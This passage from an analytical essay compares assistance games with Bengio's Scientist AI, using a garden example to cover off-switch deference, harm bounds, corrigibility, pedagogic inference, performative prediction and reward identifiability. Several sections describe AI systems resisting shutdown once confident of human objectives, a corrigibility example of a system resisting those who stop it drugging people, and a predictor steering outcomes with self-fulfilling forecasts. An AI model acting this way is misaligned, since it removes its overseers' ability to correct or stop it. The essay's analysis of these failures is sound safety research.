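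Between these extremes, a machine may bypass a perfectly rational person. In one of their examples, a woman wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only her assistant knows whether the deletion program suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the old program is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. Running the new program is worth +5 on version 2.0 and −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer. If the assistant always waits for her approval, her best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs the old program without asking and waits only with the new one, the average rises to 7/4. The assistant already knows her preferences in this example, and the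 result depends on who knows which fact about the computer. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information can make the best machine defer less.

These results suggest that the machine defers because the other party has useful information, whether about a wish or an operating system. Still, there is a case for the assistance-game view. She may or may not know more than the machine about fungi, but in the basic game she always knows her own objective, so a machine that is unsure of it has a reason to consult her in particular. If the machine were certain she wanted to keep the shrub, the laboratory test would still be worth up to 0.8 to it, but it would have no reason to ask her anything unless she knew about the fungus.

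### Three uses of the same posterior

A system could simply report its probabilities, as Scientist AI is meant to do. In the garden, it would report a probability of 0.5 that digging destroys a healthy shrub she wants to keep, and people would decide what to do. Given the same probability, a guardrail with a threshold of, say, 5 percent would veto the removal. An assistance-game machine would choose the option with the highest expected value, which may be to ask a question. The table compares the three as evidence comes in. The last column assumes that questions and tests take little time or effort.

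| Evidence so far | Reported probability of harm | Guardrail | Expected value of removal | Expected-value maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The watering only | 0.50 | Blocks | −7.67 | Asks her (worth 1.67) or tests the shrub (1.50) |
| Shrub is diseased | 0 | Allows | +3.60 | Removes the shrub |
| Shrub is healthy | 0.86 | Blocks | −15.71 | Asks her (worth 1.43) |
| She wants a lawn | 0 | Allows | +10.00 | Removes the shrub |
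| She wants to keep it | 0.60 | Blocks | −11.20 | Tests the shrub (worth 0.80) |

The guardrail and the maximizer never differ on removal in this example, but they easily could. Suppose further evidence left a 20 percent chance that the shrub is healthy and wanted, and an 80 percent chance that she wants a lawn. Removal would then be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = +4. A maximizer that couldn't ask her would remove the shrub, but the guardrail would still block the removal because its rule doesn't include what she gains from a new lawn. If the designers had set the threshold at 55 percent, the guardrail would have allowed removal at the start, when removing the shrub was worth −7.67.

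Only the maximizer asks questions, because only the maximizer has a payoff that an answer could improve. The guardrail just leaves the shrub standing, so someone else has to think of asking her. For the same reason, only the maximizer needs a theorem about off switches. A system that reports probabilities and has no goals loses nothing when someone turns it off. Asking and deferring therefore seem to come from acting on the posterior, as the reduction implies. However, a guardrail normally checks the actions of another system, and that system does act on its goals. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that such an agent hasn't learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate.

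### A bound on the probability of harm

The probability of harm, averaged across theories, can be 0.5 even when one quite plausible theory predicts certain harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a bound on the probability of harm under the true theory, although nobody knows which theory that is. They imagine a committee of equally wise people, one of whom has the right theory. If every member accepts that an action is safe enough, the one who is right does too. Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the researchers apply this test only to the credible ones.

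It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory on the committee if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let δ be the risk of failure that the designers accept, and P(τ*) the prior probability of the true theory. If α is smaller than δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the committee's highest estimate for any action.

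The proof relies on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. Since the combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1, the true theory's share of it then remains above α, so the theory stays on the committee. The proof doesn't require the observations to be independent, so it also covers data that an agent's own actions have shaped.

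Each of the four garden theories had a prior of 1/4. If the designers accept a δ of 0.2, then α must be below 0.05. All four theories pass this threshold, because even the least probable has a posterior of 1/12, or about 0.083. One predicts that removal will certainly cause harm, so the bound is 1, compared with the average of 0.5. The guardrail will block the removal until the theory that the shrub is healthy and wanted has a posterior below about 5 percent.

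The bound assumes that the true theory is among those considered and has a positive prior, that someone has already specified what counts as harm, and that a computer can estimate the posterior. Its usefulness depends on how large that prior is. If the prior halves for every extra bit, a true theory that takes a thousand bits to write down has a prior of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. α would have to be smaller still, and the set of theories consulted would then include nearly every theory that anyone could think of.

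Caution reduced reward even in the small experiment with ten options and an exploding device. Over 10,000 runs, a guardrail with a very low α rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions but little reward. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average. Even a guardrail that was given the true theory allowed many explosions with a threshold of 10 percent, because taking a 10 percent risk 25 times gives a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion.

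### When the uncertainty runs out

The off-switch result assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this concession into an objection. Arbital was a website on AI alignment and mathematics, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote much of its alignment material. The argument starts with an AI that considers three objectives equally likely, where no outcome is good for all three. The AI believes that people know the right objective and pursue it tolerably well. It has begun to pursue the first objective when it sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button, and it concludes that the right one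 must be the second or the third. If its only alternative to shutdown is a compromise between those two, it should welcome shutdown, provided that people pursuing the right objective imperfectly would do better than the compromise.

But the AI could also avoid the shutdown, study people until it knows which objective is right, and then pursue that objective more effectively than people can. For a very capable system, this is the better option. Such a system would foresee this from the start, so it might resist shutdown before it had learned anything.

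Arbital argues that making the objective impossible to learn doesn't help. If people's behaviour gives no evidence about the objective, the AI has no reason to defer to them. Uncertainty that nothing can resolve amounts to a fixed objective, as Russell himself grants.

A machine could reach this point in the garden example too. After a month of watching the woman and reading her notes, it might be 99.9 percent sure that she wants a lawn. If it thinks she misspeaks one time in a hundred, the earlier rule implies that it should treat her shout of "Stop!" as a slip of the tongue.

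That would be harmless if the machine were right, but the critics worry that it won't be. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blogger's account of the dispute between MIRI and Russell's research centre at Berkeley, imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only what that colour is. People could correct it about the colour indefinitely without giving it any reason to doubt that it should make paperclips.

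*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) made much the same point before anyone proposed the off-switch game. The paper defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. In its example, programmers tell a system to maximize people's inner satisfaction, expecting that they can always complain if something goes wrong. The system investigates whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, then resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

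Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives a numerical example. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10 percent of cases, a programming error flips a sign, so the machine calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. The faulty machine then chooses the risky action whatever θ is and whatever the human says. In 5 percent of cases, the machine is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. This lowers her average outcome by 2.5, and since she can never gain more than 2, she is better off without the machine. Adding a shutdown command that the machine evaluates in the usual way changes nothing, because the faulty machine calculates no benefit from obeying it.

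A defender of assistance games can reply that the fault in all these stories lies in the prior or the code. If the machine gives the person's true objective a positive probability and reasons correctly, then by the time it overrules her it will usually be right about what she wants. *Human Control* (2023) proves a related result, that a machine in an assistance game shuts down when it should if certain conditions hold. These include that the machine has correctly learned the human's values and knows what she has observed, and that she asks for a shutdown only when one is needed. Carey accepts that the original theorems hold when the machine's posterior is correct. But he argues that people want a shutdown button for when everything else has failed, and that the posterior may well be wrong then.

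Another reply is that full certainty may be a long way off, and until then an uncertain machine defers on many questions, which gives people time to improve their models of human values. This seems a reasonable defence of assistance games as a stopgap, though it offers no way to tell when they no longer suffice.

The objection weakens the idea that uncertainty about objectives is special more than it weakens the reduction. A gardener stops waiting for laboratory reports once he is sure of the diagnosis, and the reduction implies that a machine will stop consulting the woman for the same reason. The harm bound also shares the weakness Carey identifies in the off-switch theorem, since neither holds if the truth has a prior of zero. A further question is whether even a machine with a good prior could ever determine people's objective from their behaviour.

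### Priorities and missing preferences

If uncertainty can't guarantee that a machine will obey a shutdown command, designers could make it obey without calculating whether obedience has the higher expected value. In Carey's game, hard-wiring obedience restores a positive average payoff of 0.9. The human tells the machine to take the safe action and then to shut down. A working machine earns 1 from the safe action, while a faulty one takes the risky action but shuts down before doing harm. Carey would like the shutdown code to be a small module that engineers can verify separately. He also shows that a faulty machine will still bypass the module if it can find a way, so the machine must have no incentive to bypass it.

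*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function, maximized in the usual way, can meet all five of its criteria for corrigibility across a broad class of POMDPs. It proposes several separate objectives in strict order of priority, so that the machine considers its task only after it has satisfied the safety objectives. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also recommends a strict order. If obeying a shutdown command is worth 100 points, a task worth 101 points will outweigh it, and a strict priority prevents this. The priority is close to a veto, because the machine still maximizes expected value, but only among the actions that the higher priority permits.

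Benavoli and his co-authors agree with Russell that uncertainty is necessary. They prove that if the person is only boundedly rational, a machine that makes a single best prediction of her preferences won't reliably stay under her supervision, and that it needs to represent its uncertainty about them explicitly. But they think uncertainty is not enough, because the usual models assume her preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options she prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

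Suppose the machine asks whether she would like roses or vegetables where the shrub stood, and she cannot compare the two. Forced to choose, she says roses on Monday and vegetables on Thursday. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person in this position will look irrational to the machine because she seems to reverse herself. In the off-switch game, a machine has less reason to wait for somebody who seems to make mistakes. A machine that assumes complete preferences could therefore become less willing to defer to her, even though she made no mistake.

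A defender of the reduction could reply that each value of θ can stand for a set of rankings, with the woman preferring roses only if every ranking in the set puts roses first. The machine could then keep a probability distribution over such sets and update it as before. But the rule for acting on the posterior would no longer work. If her rankings disagree about roses and vegetables, the machine has no single value to average and needs another rule for choosing between them.

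## Whether the system's own conduct changes what it can infer

If the reduction holds, an assistance-game machine and Scientist AI could share one posterior and differ only in how they use it. But a posterior depends on likelihoods, and how likely a person is to do something may depend on who is watching and what the watcher will do next.

Converting an assistance game into a POMDP held the human's policy π_H(a_H | s, θ) fixed and used it as the likelihood. If the human adapts to the machine, her policy becomes π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ), where b is the machine's current belief about her objective and a_R is the machine's action. The likelihood is then *policy-dependent*. The machine can't learn it from a record of how people garden, because it depends on what this particular machine believes and will do.

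### One action, two readings

Suppose the woman's garden has weeds and a shrub. If she wants a bare lawn, both have to go, and she doesn't mind which goes first. If she wants to keep the shrub, she will only pull weeds. The machine is 80 percent sure that she wants a lawn. After watching her do one job, it will either dig up the shrub or leave it. Digging up a shrub she wants would be as bad as leaving one she doesn't. She says nothing and starts pulling weeds.

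A *literal* machine assumes that she works as if she were alone. Someone who wants a lawn is equally likely to start with either job, so the likelihood of weeding is 0.5 if she wants a lawn and 1 if she wants to keep the shrub. The posterior probability that she wants to keep it is 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 1/3, so the machine digs up the shrub.

Another machine assumes that she is trying to teach it what she wants. If she wanted a lawn and knew that it was watching, she would remove the shrub first, because that would show that she wanted a lawn. She started with the weeds, so the machine infers that she wants to keep the shrub. Under this assumption, the likelihood of weeding first given a wish for a lawn is 0 instead of 0.5, and the posterior for keeping the shrub is 1 instead of 1/3.

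Both machines apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same action, but they make different assumptions about how she chooses it. Her choice depends on what the machine can do. If it could only watch, she would gain nothing by signalling, and a woman who wanted a lawn could start with either job. Weeding would again give a posterior of 1/3.

### Why an expert is not the best teacher

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in 2016 that when a human and a robot follow the best pair of policies, the human does not always act as she would alone. Their game with paperclips (worth θ each) and staples (worth 1 − θ each) shows why. As before, the human makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

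The earlier calculation assumed that she makes two staples if θ is below 1/3. Somebody who ignored the robot would make two staples whenever θ is below 1/2, two paperclips whenever it is above 1/2, and one of each only if she valued them equally. Suppose the robot expects this and θ is 0.49. If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02 to her, and the robot follows with 90 staples worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, they are worth only 1, but the robot infers that θ is 1/2 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items but gains about 4 overall. One of each is her better choice whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92.

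Once she behaves this way, her choice of two staples implies that θ is below 41/92, and the robot's best estimate of θ is about 0.22. If she acted as though alone, the same choice would give an estimate of 0.25.

The 2016 paper also includes a navigation task in which a robot learns from a demonstration which places are valuable. An expert who takes the most rewarding route teaches it little more than where the highest reward is. An instructive demonstration passes through both high-reward places, so the robot can estimate the whole map better. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors conclude that designers should expect people to depart from expert behaviour in order to communicate.

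### Teaching and pragmatic inference

If she adapts to the robot, the robot should interpret her differently, and she should then adapt to the new interpretation. In principle she needs a belief about the robot's belief about her, and so on without end. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, stop the regress with a model from the psychology of teaching. The person chooses action a_H with a probability proportional to

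exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)).

Q is the total payoff the pair can expect if she takes that action, given her objective and the robot's present belief, and β measures how reliably she picks the better action. The robot uses this expression as its likelihood. But Q includes the robot's later actions, which depend on how it interprets her present action, so the likelihood and the plan have to be solved together. In a consistent solution, she teaches the robot her objective through her actions, and the robot interprets them as a listener interprets a speaker who chose her words to be understood. Linguists call this kind of interpretation *pragmatic*.

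In one test in a simulated kitchen, a person wants soup but the robot believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that interprets her actions literally fails to infer the right recipe. Given the same actions, a pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup.

With four possible recipes and a fairly reliable person (β = 5), the pair cooked the right meal 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when she acted as a lone expert and the robot took her actions literally. With a very erratic person (β = 1), the figures were 29 and 24 percent. Because the simulated people behaved exactly as the model assumed, the results show how much a correct interpretation helps, but not how often real people teach this way.

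The model is open to doubt because it assumes that the person can work out what the robot believes. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), people may find it easier to do a task nearly optimally than to teach it optimally, because a teacher also has to think about how the robot learns.

A second problem is that there may be several consistent solutions. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for blue seems natural, but if both players expect the opposite, pressing blue for red works just as well, and neither has a reason to change. Fisac and colleagues suggest that people usually settle on whichever convention stands out, and that robots will need to do the same.

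### When she isn't teaching

A machine that expects to be taught can draw the wrong conclusion when the person isn't teaching. In the garden, a woman who wants a lawn and ignores the machine will start with the weeds half the time. The machine will then be certain, wrongly, that she wants to keep the shrub. The table gives the probability that each machine treats the shrub as she wishes, with the same 80 percent prior that she wants a lawn.

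| | Literal machine | Machine that expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
| She works as if alone | 80% | 60% |
| She teaches | 80% | 100% |

A machine that reads a person's actions literally, as though she were acting alone, does equally well whether she acts that way or tries to teach it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) prove that the literal reading is more robust to mistaking one kind of person for the other in any game where both players share a payoff, and their experiments with human data support the theorem. If she acts as though alone, the literal machine is by definition the best response to her, so no other reading can do better. If she teaches, she chooses her actions to get the best result from the machine, so her teaching doesn't make the literal machine do worse.

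A machine could treat whether she is teaching as one more unknown. If it thought there was an even chance that she was, the probability of her weeding if she wants a lawn would be 0.25, and the posterior probability that she wants to keep the shrub would be 1/2. This fits the reduction well, since whether she is teaching is a fact about her.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the teaching reading on different grounds. They argue that, whether or not it is true of the person, it makes the robot more responsive to what she does and so gives her more control over the result. In their main example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player has one left to place. The first shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top.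 A block at the side therefore fits either shape, just as weeding fits either wish.

If a literal robot starts with probability b on the first shape, seeing her place a block at the side raises that probability to at most 2b / (1 + b), however rational the robot assumes her to be. When b is below 1/3, this maximum is below 1/2, so the robot finishes the second shape whatever she does, even if she wants the first. Lazarski and Fisac call this robot incorrigible, meaning that she can't steer it to her goal from its starting belief.

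The method breaks the tie by assuming that the person is teaching a literal robot that sometimes errs. With b at 0.2 and the noise level used in the paper's plots, this robot follows a side block with another side block about 34 percent of the time, which spoils the second shape. It follows a top block with a second top block only about 12 percent of the time. Someone who wants the second shape therefore has a reason to start with the top, even though both moves fit. A side block is then evidence for the first shape, and a robot that interprets it this way approaches certainty as the person's reliability increases.

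In some games, one round of this reasoning is enough: the person acts to teach a robot that would take their actions literally, and the robot interprets those actions as teaching. Lazarski and Fisac prove that the resulting pair is optimal if every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the person's reward. The pair does as well as two players who both knew the goal from the start, and a computer can find the solution about as quickly as if the robot knew the goal.

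The method doesn't cover games in which one action is the best signal for two goals. It also needs a very reliable person when b is low and the imagined literal robot rarely errs. That robot would finish the second shape after either opening move, so a person who wants that shape has hardly any reason to signal. The evidence consists of proofs and computed beliefs for the block task, with no human participants.

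### Predictions that change what they predict

Even a system that only reports probabilities can affect what it predicts, because people read its reports and act on them. Suppose a town publishes the probability *q* that a road will jam on Friday. Drivers who see a high number choose another route, so the true probability of a jam is 0.9 − 0.8*q*. If the town publishes 0.9, the true probability falls to 0.18 and the forecast is badly wrong. A forecast of 0.5 is *self-consistent*, because publishing it makes the true probability 0.5.

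Computer scientists use the term *performative prediction* for forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict. Fornasiere and colleagues list earlier names for this, including self-fulfilling prophecy in sociology and reflexivity in economics. They also describe a dilemma in which a predictor that ignores the effect of its forecasts will make systematic errors, while one that accounts for the effect may have an incentive to choose self-fulfilling forecasts.

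Sometimes more than one forecast would be correct once published. Suppose depositors panic if the published probability that their bank will fail is 0.3 or more, and the bank then fails with probability 0.99. Otherwise it fails with probability 0.05. Either 0.05 or 0.99 would be correct if published, but publishing 0.99 would almost certainly ruin the bank. In other cases, no forecast would be correct. For example, drivers switching routes in response to a forecast could make the probability of a jam 0.1 when the forecast exceeds 0.5 and 0.9 otherwise.

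Bengio and colleagues deal with this in three places in their 2026 design. The first is the model of the world, which treats a published prediction as an intervention. Seeing a well-informed forecaster publish 0.9 is evidence that the road was already likely to jam, but making the system publish 0.9 changes only what happens afterwards and gives no evidence about the past. The Predictor therefore learns to estimate how probable a jam is if the published number is *q*, for different values of *q*. The choice of *q* may change its estimates of the future but never of the past, so the posterior given the existing data stays well defined. Fornasiere and colleagues admit that making these hypothetical estimates accurate is an open problem.

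The second place is training, which must be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that nothing in it may reward, penalize or select a Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The dataset is fixed for each training run, and engineers can't choose between saved versions of the network by checking which forecasts turned out better after release. In the bank example, selecting for accuracy after release would favour the forecast that causes the collapse, because failure with probability 0.99 is easier to predict than survival with probability 0.95. The dataset for a later run may include people's responses to the forecasts as ordinary evidence.

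Bengio and his co-authors also propose a formal test for this property. If a rearrangement of future events leaves the past unchanged and the prior can't distinguish it from the original, a consequence-invariant training process must treat a Predictor and its rearranged counterpart alike. Their example is a point that moves one step left or right at a time, where any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 for a step to the right is self-fulfilling. A dishonest predictor could use such forecasts to steer the point towards, say, +5. A fully invariant one can't, because left and right are mirror images in this model. It has to forecast 1/2 at zero, and any pull it exerts on one side must have an equal and opposite pull on the other.

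The protection has gaps. Steering towards zero passes the test, because zero is its own mirror image. The requirement also applies to the training process, and an imperfectly trained Predictor may still break the symmetry by making lopsided errors. Bengio and his co-authors leave for future work how the formal test relates to the plain rule against feedback from consequences.

The third place is the software around the Predictor, which decides what to release. If several answers are self-consistent, the software must choose between them by explicit, auditable rules. One such rule is to prefer the answer with the lowest predicted harm, which would be 0.05 for the bank. This rule does pursue an outcome, but it is written in code that people can inspect. Fornasiere and his co-authors mention that the choice could instead ignore consequences, for example by picking the answer that commits least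 about the future. If no answer is self-consistent, the software can release the one with the smallest mismatch.

If the woman learns that her hired gardener consults the Predictor about what she wants, she has the same reason to teach as she had with the assistance-game machine, because the gardener will act on what the Predictor infers. The likelihood of her weeding then depends on the published forecast, just as it depended on the robot's belief in the game. A Predictor trained on records of people who didn't know about it would interpret her actions literally, unless it could also infer how people behave when they know.

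### Choosing what to find out

Engineers sometimes build one component to estimate the state of a system and another to act on the estimate. This works best when the actions don't affect what the first component can learn, but in the garden they do.

Two machines start with the same prior of 0.2 that she wants to keep the shrub. The first clears weeds in a far corner and sees nothing relevant, so its probability stays at 20 percent. The second sets a spade down beside the shrub and waits. She objects with probability 0.9 if she wants the shrub and 0.1 if she doesn't, since the spade might just be in her way. These are the numbers from the wet-grass example, so the second machine's probability rises to about 69 percent if she objects and falls to about 3 percent if she stays silent. Neither machine has made a mistake, and they use the same likelihoods, but their posteriors differ because the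 second chose an action that would reveal something about what she wants.

In the model that Fisac and his co-authors solved, the robot plans by taking into account how its own actions and the person's will affect its later beliefs. Inference and control are even more closely linked in this model, because the robot needs to know what it would do next to interpret what the person has just done.

Scientist AI has no such plan. Fornasiere and his co-authors write that if two theories fit the past equally well, the system averages over them and has no drive to find an experiment that would distinguish them. People can still run the experiment and add the result to the data, so the evidence depends on what they choose to test rather than on the system's own conduct.

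### How much of the shared posterior survives

The reduction of human objectives to ordinary unknowns holds up fairly well. The machine's effect on the woman is a fact about the world, and so is her habit of teaching. A Predictor that knew the machine's policy and saw everything the machine saw could in principle compute the same posterior over her wishes, so the teaching results don't require a special kind of probability for objectives.

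The claim that the designs differ only in how they use the posterior is much weaker. The systems would usually have different evidence, because people act differently around a machine that will help them and because only one of the systems chooses its actions to learn from people. The same human action may also have a different likelihood under each design.

This complicates the proposal to turn LawZero's Predictor into something like Russell's machine by adding a rule for choosing actions. If the Predictor's likelihoods came from people gardening unobserved, the result would be the literal machine, which digs up the shrub when she starts with the weeds. To avoid this, its builders would have to work out how she would behave in front of the new machine. That depends on the machine's policy, which they can't compute until they have the posterior.

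The builders would have to look for a policy and an interpretation that fit each other, much as LawZero looks for a forecast that remains true after publication. There may be several such pairs, as with the coloured buttons and the bank. The builders couldn't learn which pair she will expect from more records of people gardening alone.

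## Whether behaviour can reveal an objective

When the woman watered her shrub, the machine became more confident that she wanted to keep it. That inference relied on assumed likelihoods, which describe a person who mostly does what serves her wishes. If she mostly did the opposite, the likelihoods would swap, and the same watering would make it 83 percent probable that she wants a bare lawn. If the machine considered both kinds of person equally likely, the probability that she wants to keep the shrub would stay at 50 percent however often she watered it.

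A person's *planner* is the rule that turns her objective and beliefs into behaviour, including her mistakes. In an assistance game, the designers specify the planner by writing down the human's policy π_H for every value of the objective θ. With real people, a machine has to infer both the planner and the objective from the same behaviour, which may make θ unlike other latent variables.

### One record, three women

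Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume that a machine has an accurate model of how the world works and can predict what a person would do in every situation she could face, so observing her further would add no information. They then ask which pairs of planner and reward function would produce her behaviour.

Suppose the woman can water the shrub, ignore it or dig it up, and she waters it. Let R be a reward function that gives these actions the values 1, 0 and −1. At least three different women would also water the shrub.

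| Woman | Value of watering, ignoring, digging up | Planner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 1, 0, −1 (R) | Picks the highest value | Waters |
| Perfectly mistaken | −1, 0, 1 (−R) | Picks the lowest value | Waters |
| Rule-follower | 0, 0, 0 | Follows a fixed rule, whatever the values | Waters |

The perfectly mistaken woman wants the shrub dead but always chooses the worst available means of killing it. If a heatwave made shade better for the shrub than water, the competent woman would shade it, and so would the perfectly mistaken one, because her reversed reward and reversed choice cancel out. The rule-follower would shade it too, because the rule also covers heatwaves.

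Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every behaviour, given a suitable planner. This holds because a planner that ignores its reward function can produce any behaviour. Without assumptions about the planner, then, behaviour can't rule out any objective.

This matters because the three women need different help. A machine serving the competent woman should look after the shrub, and one serving the perfectly mistaken woman should dig it up. If the machine gives R and −R equal probability, every action has an expected value of 0, so the machine has no basis for choosing.

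The machine can't find out by asking her either, because her answer is one more action. The perfectly mistaken woman also says "Keep the shrub", and also shouts "Stop!" when the machine picks up a spade. In the off-switch game, the robot could learn something about the value of its action from the human's decision only because it had a model of how she decides.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the sensible pair

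When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and the prior in Scientist AI also favours simpler hypotheses. One might expect this preference to favour the hypothesis that the woman is competent, because the idea of a person who is wrong about everything seems contrived.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring simpler explanations is not enough to infer a person's objective from their behaviour. Each explanation pairs a reward function, which represents the objective, with a planner, which turns it into behaviour. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it.

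1. Running the planner on the reward function yields the person's behaviour. Any pair that fits therefore contains a full description of her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest such description.
2. The rule-follower's pair consists of that description plus a short instruction to ignore the reward. It is therefore about as short as a fitting pair can be. The same is true of a woman whose only wish is to do whatever she in fact does, with a reward of 1 for her actual action and 0 for any other.
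3. A sensible pair needs more, because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are.

A goal doesn't necessarily describe behaviour more briefly than a rule does. "She wants a healthy shrub" summarizes thousands of separate actions, but so does the rule "do what a competent woman who wanted a healthy shrub would do". The rule-follower can act on that rule without wanting a healthy shrub herself.

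The differences in length can have a large effect on the prior. Suppose her behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe, the rule-follower's pair takes 1,010 and the sensible pair takes 1,100. If each bit halves the prior, the rule-follower's pair starts out 2⁹⁰ (about 10²⁷) times more probable than the sensible one. No evidence from her behaviour can reduce that factor, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

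The prior separates the competent woman from the perfectly mistaken one less sharply. Turning the competent pair into the mistaken one takes two changes of sign, which add only a few bits. If they added five, the prior would favour the competent woman by 32 to 1. That would be a real advantage, but it would come from the programming language used to measure length, and a language in which "pick the lowest" is shorter to write than "pick the highest" could reverse it.

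Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their argument depends on the language used to describe the pairs, since the sensible pair could be a single character in a language designed for that purpose. They prove the first two steps for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. The third step is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that human mistakes are intricate. In one experiment they cite, digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include the size of this bias for each product and person. The conjecture seems plausible, but a short general theory of human error could greatly reduce the gap in length.

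### What stays open when the planner is known

Even a machine that knows the planner can't fully determine the reward. Researchers usually assume the noise rule from the simulated kitchen, written here as exp(Q/λ), where Q is the total expected payoff and a larger λ means more mistakes.

Under this rule, her errors show how strong her preferences are. If she waters a dry shrub on nine mornings out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1, so watering must be worth ln 9 × λ, or about 2.2λ, more to her than leaving it. If she never missed a morning, her choices would show only that she prefers watering, not by how much. For the same reason, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that noisy comparisons between two courses of action can reveal more about a reward function than perfectly accurate ones.

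But the noise rule has to be right. If she misses one morning in ten because she oversleeps, the figure of 2.2λ mostly reflects her sleep rather than the shrub. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning, and assumes only that her average shortfall shrinks to zero. The observer can then recover her preferred action in each situation but nothing general about the rest of her preferences. With the noise rule, the observer can bound the error in the whole reward function.

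The noise rule still leaves a gap, because Q mixes immediate reward with future reward. *Potential shaping* changes a reward function without changing behaviour. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each situation *s* and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from *s* to s′, where γ is the discount factor.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 for a watered shrub and 0 for a dry one. The change to the reward adds 9 points when a dry shrub is watered, subtracts 1 for each further day it stays watered, and subtracts 10 when it dries out. If a woman starts with a dry shrub and waters it every day, the discounted changes add up to 9 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0. If she waters it once and then lets it dry out, they add up to 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If she never waters it, the total is also 0. The change doesn't favour any plan over another, so she behaves as she did before.

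*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) calculates how much of the reward function behaviour leaves open when people follow the noise rule. With *n* situations and *k* possible actions in each, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. Behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities of the actions in each situation must add up to 1, so *n* numbers remain free. In the garden, the shrub is either dry or watered, and she can water it or leave it. The reward therefore has four numbers, and her behaviour fixes two.

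This ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse, Russell and colleagues point out that a machine needs only a reward function that leads to the right plan, and all the shaped versions lead to the same plan in the garden where it learned them. The ambiguity can matter when the machine moves to a different environment. In the woman's garden, watering always turns a dry shrub into a watered one, so the data can't show whether the 9 extra points belong to the pouring or to the change in the shrub. Suppose the machine credits the pouring and then moves to a garden with sandy soil, where the water drains away and the shrub is dry again the next morning. It could collect 9 points a day for ever by watering in vain. In general, if rewards can depend on the outcome of an action, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can take any value wherever the new environment works differently.

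The solution is to watch her in the sandy garden too. If she likes pouring water, she'll carry on, and if she wants a watered shrub, she'll probably give up. Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount rates, determines that reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this fails if shaping the true reward one way in the first environment and another way in the second would produce the same false reward. A second garden with the same soil would therefore not help distinguish her objectives.

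Economists face the same problem when they predict how people will respond to an untried policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and has changed the tax too little for past data to show the effect of a large cut. Gillingham and co-authors inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then simulated other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off. The inference was possible because they assumed that people choose rationally given their preferences.

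So once the machine has the right planner, θ looks like an ordinary latent variable that more varied data can identify. But observing more gardens doesn't help the machine tell the three women apart, because they behave alike in every garden.

### Could an experiment tell them apart?

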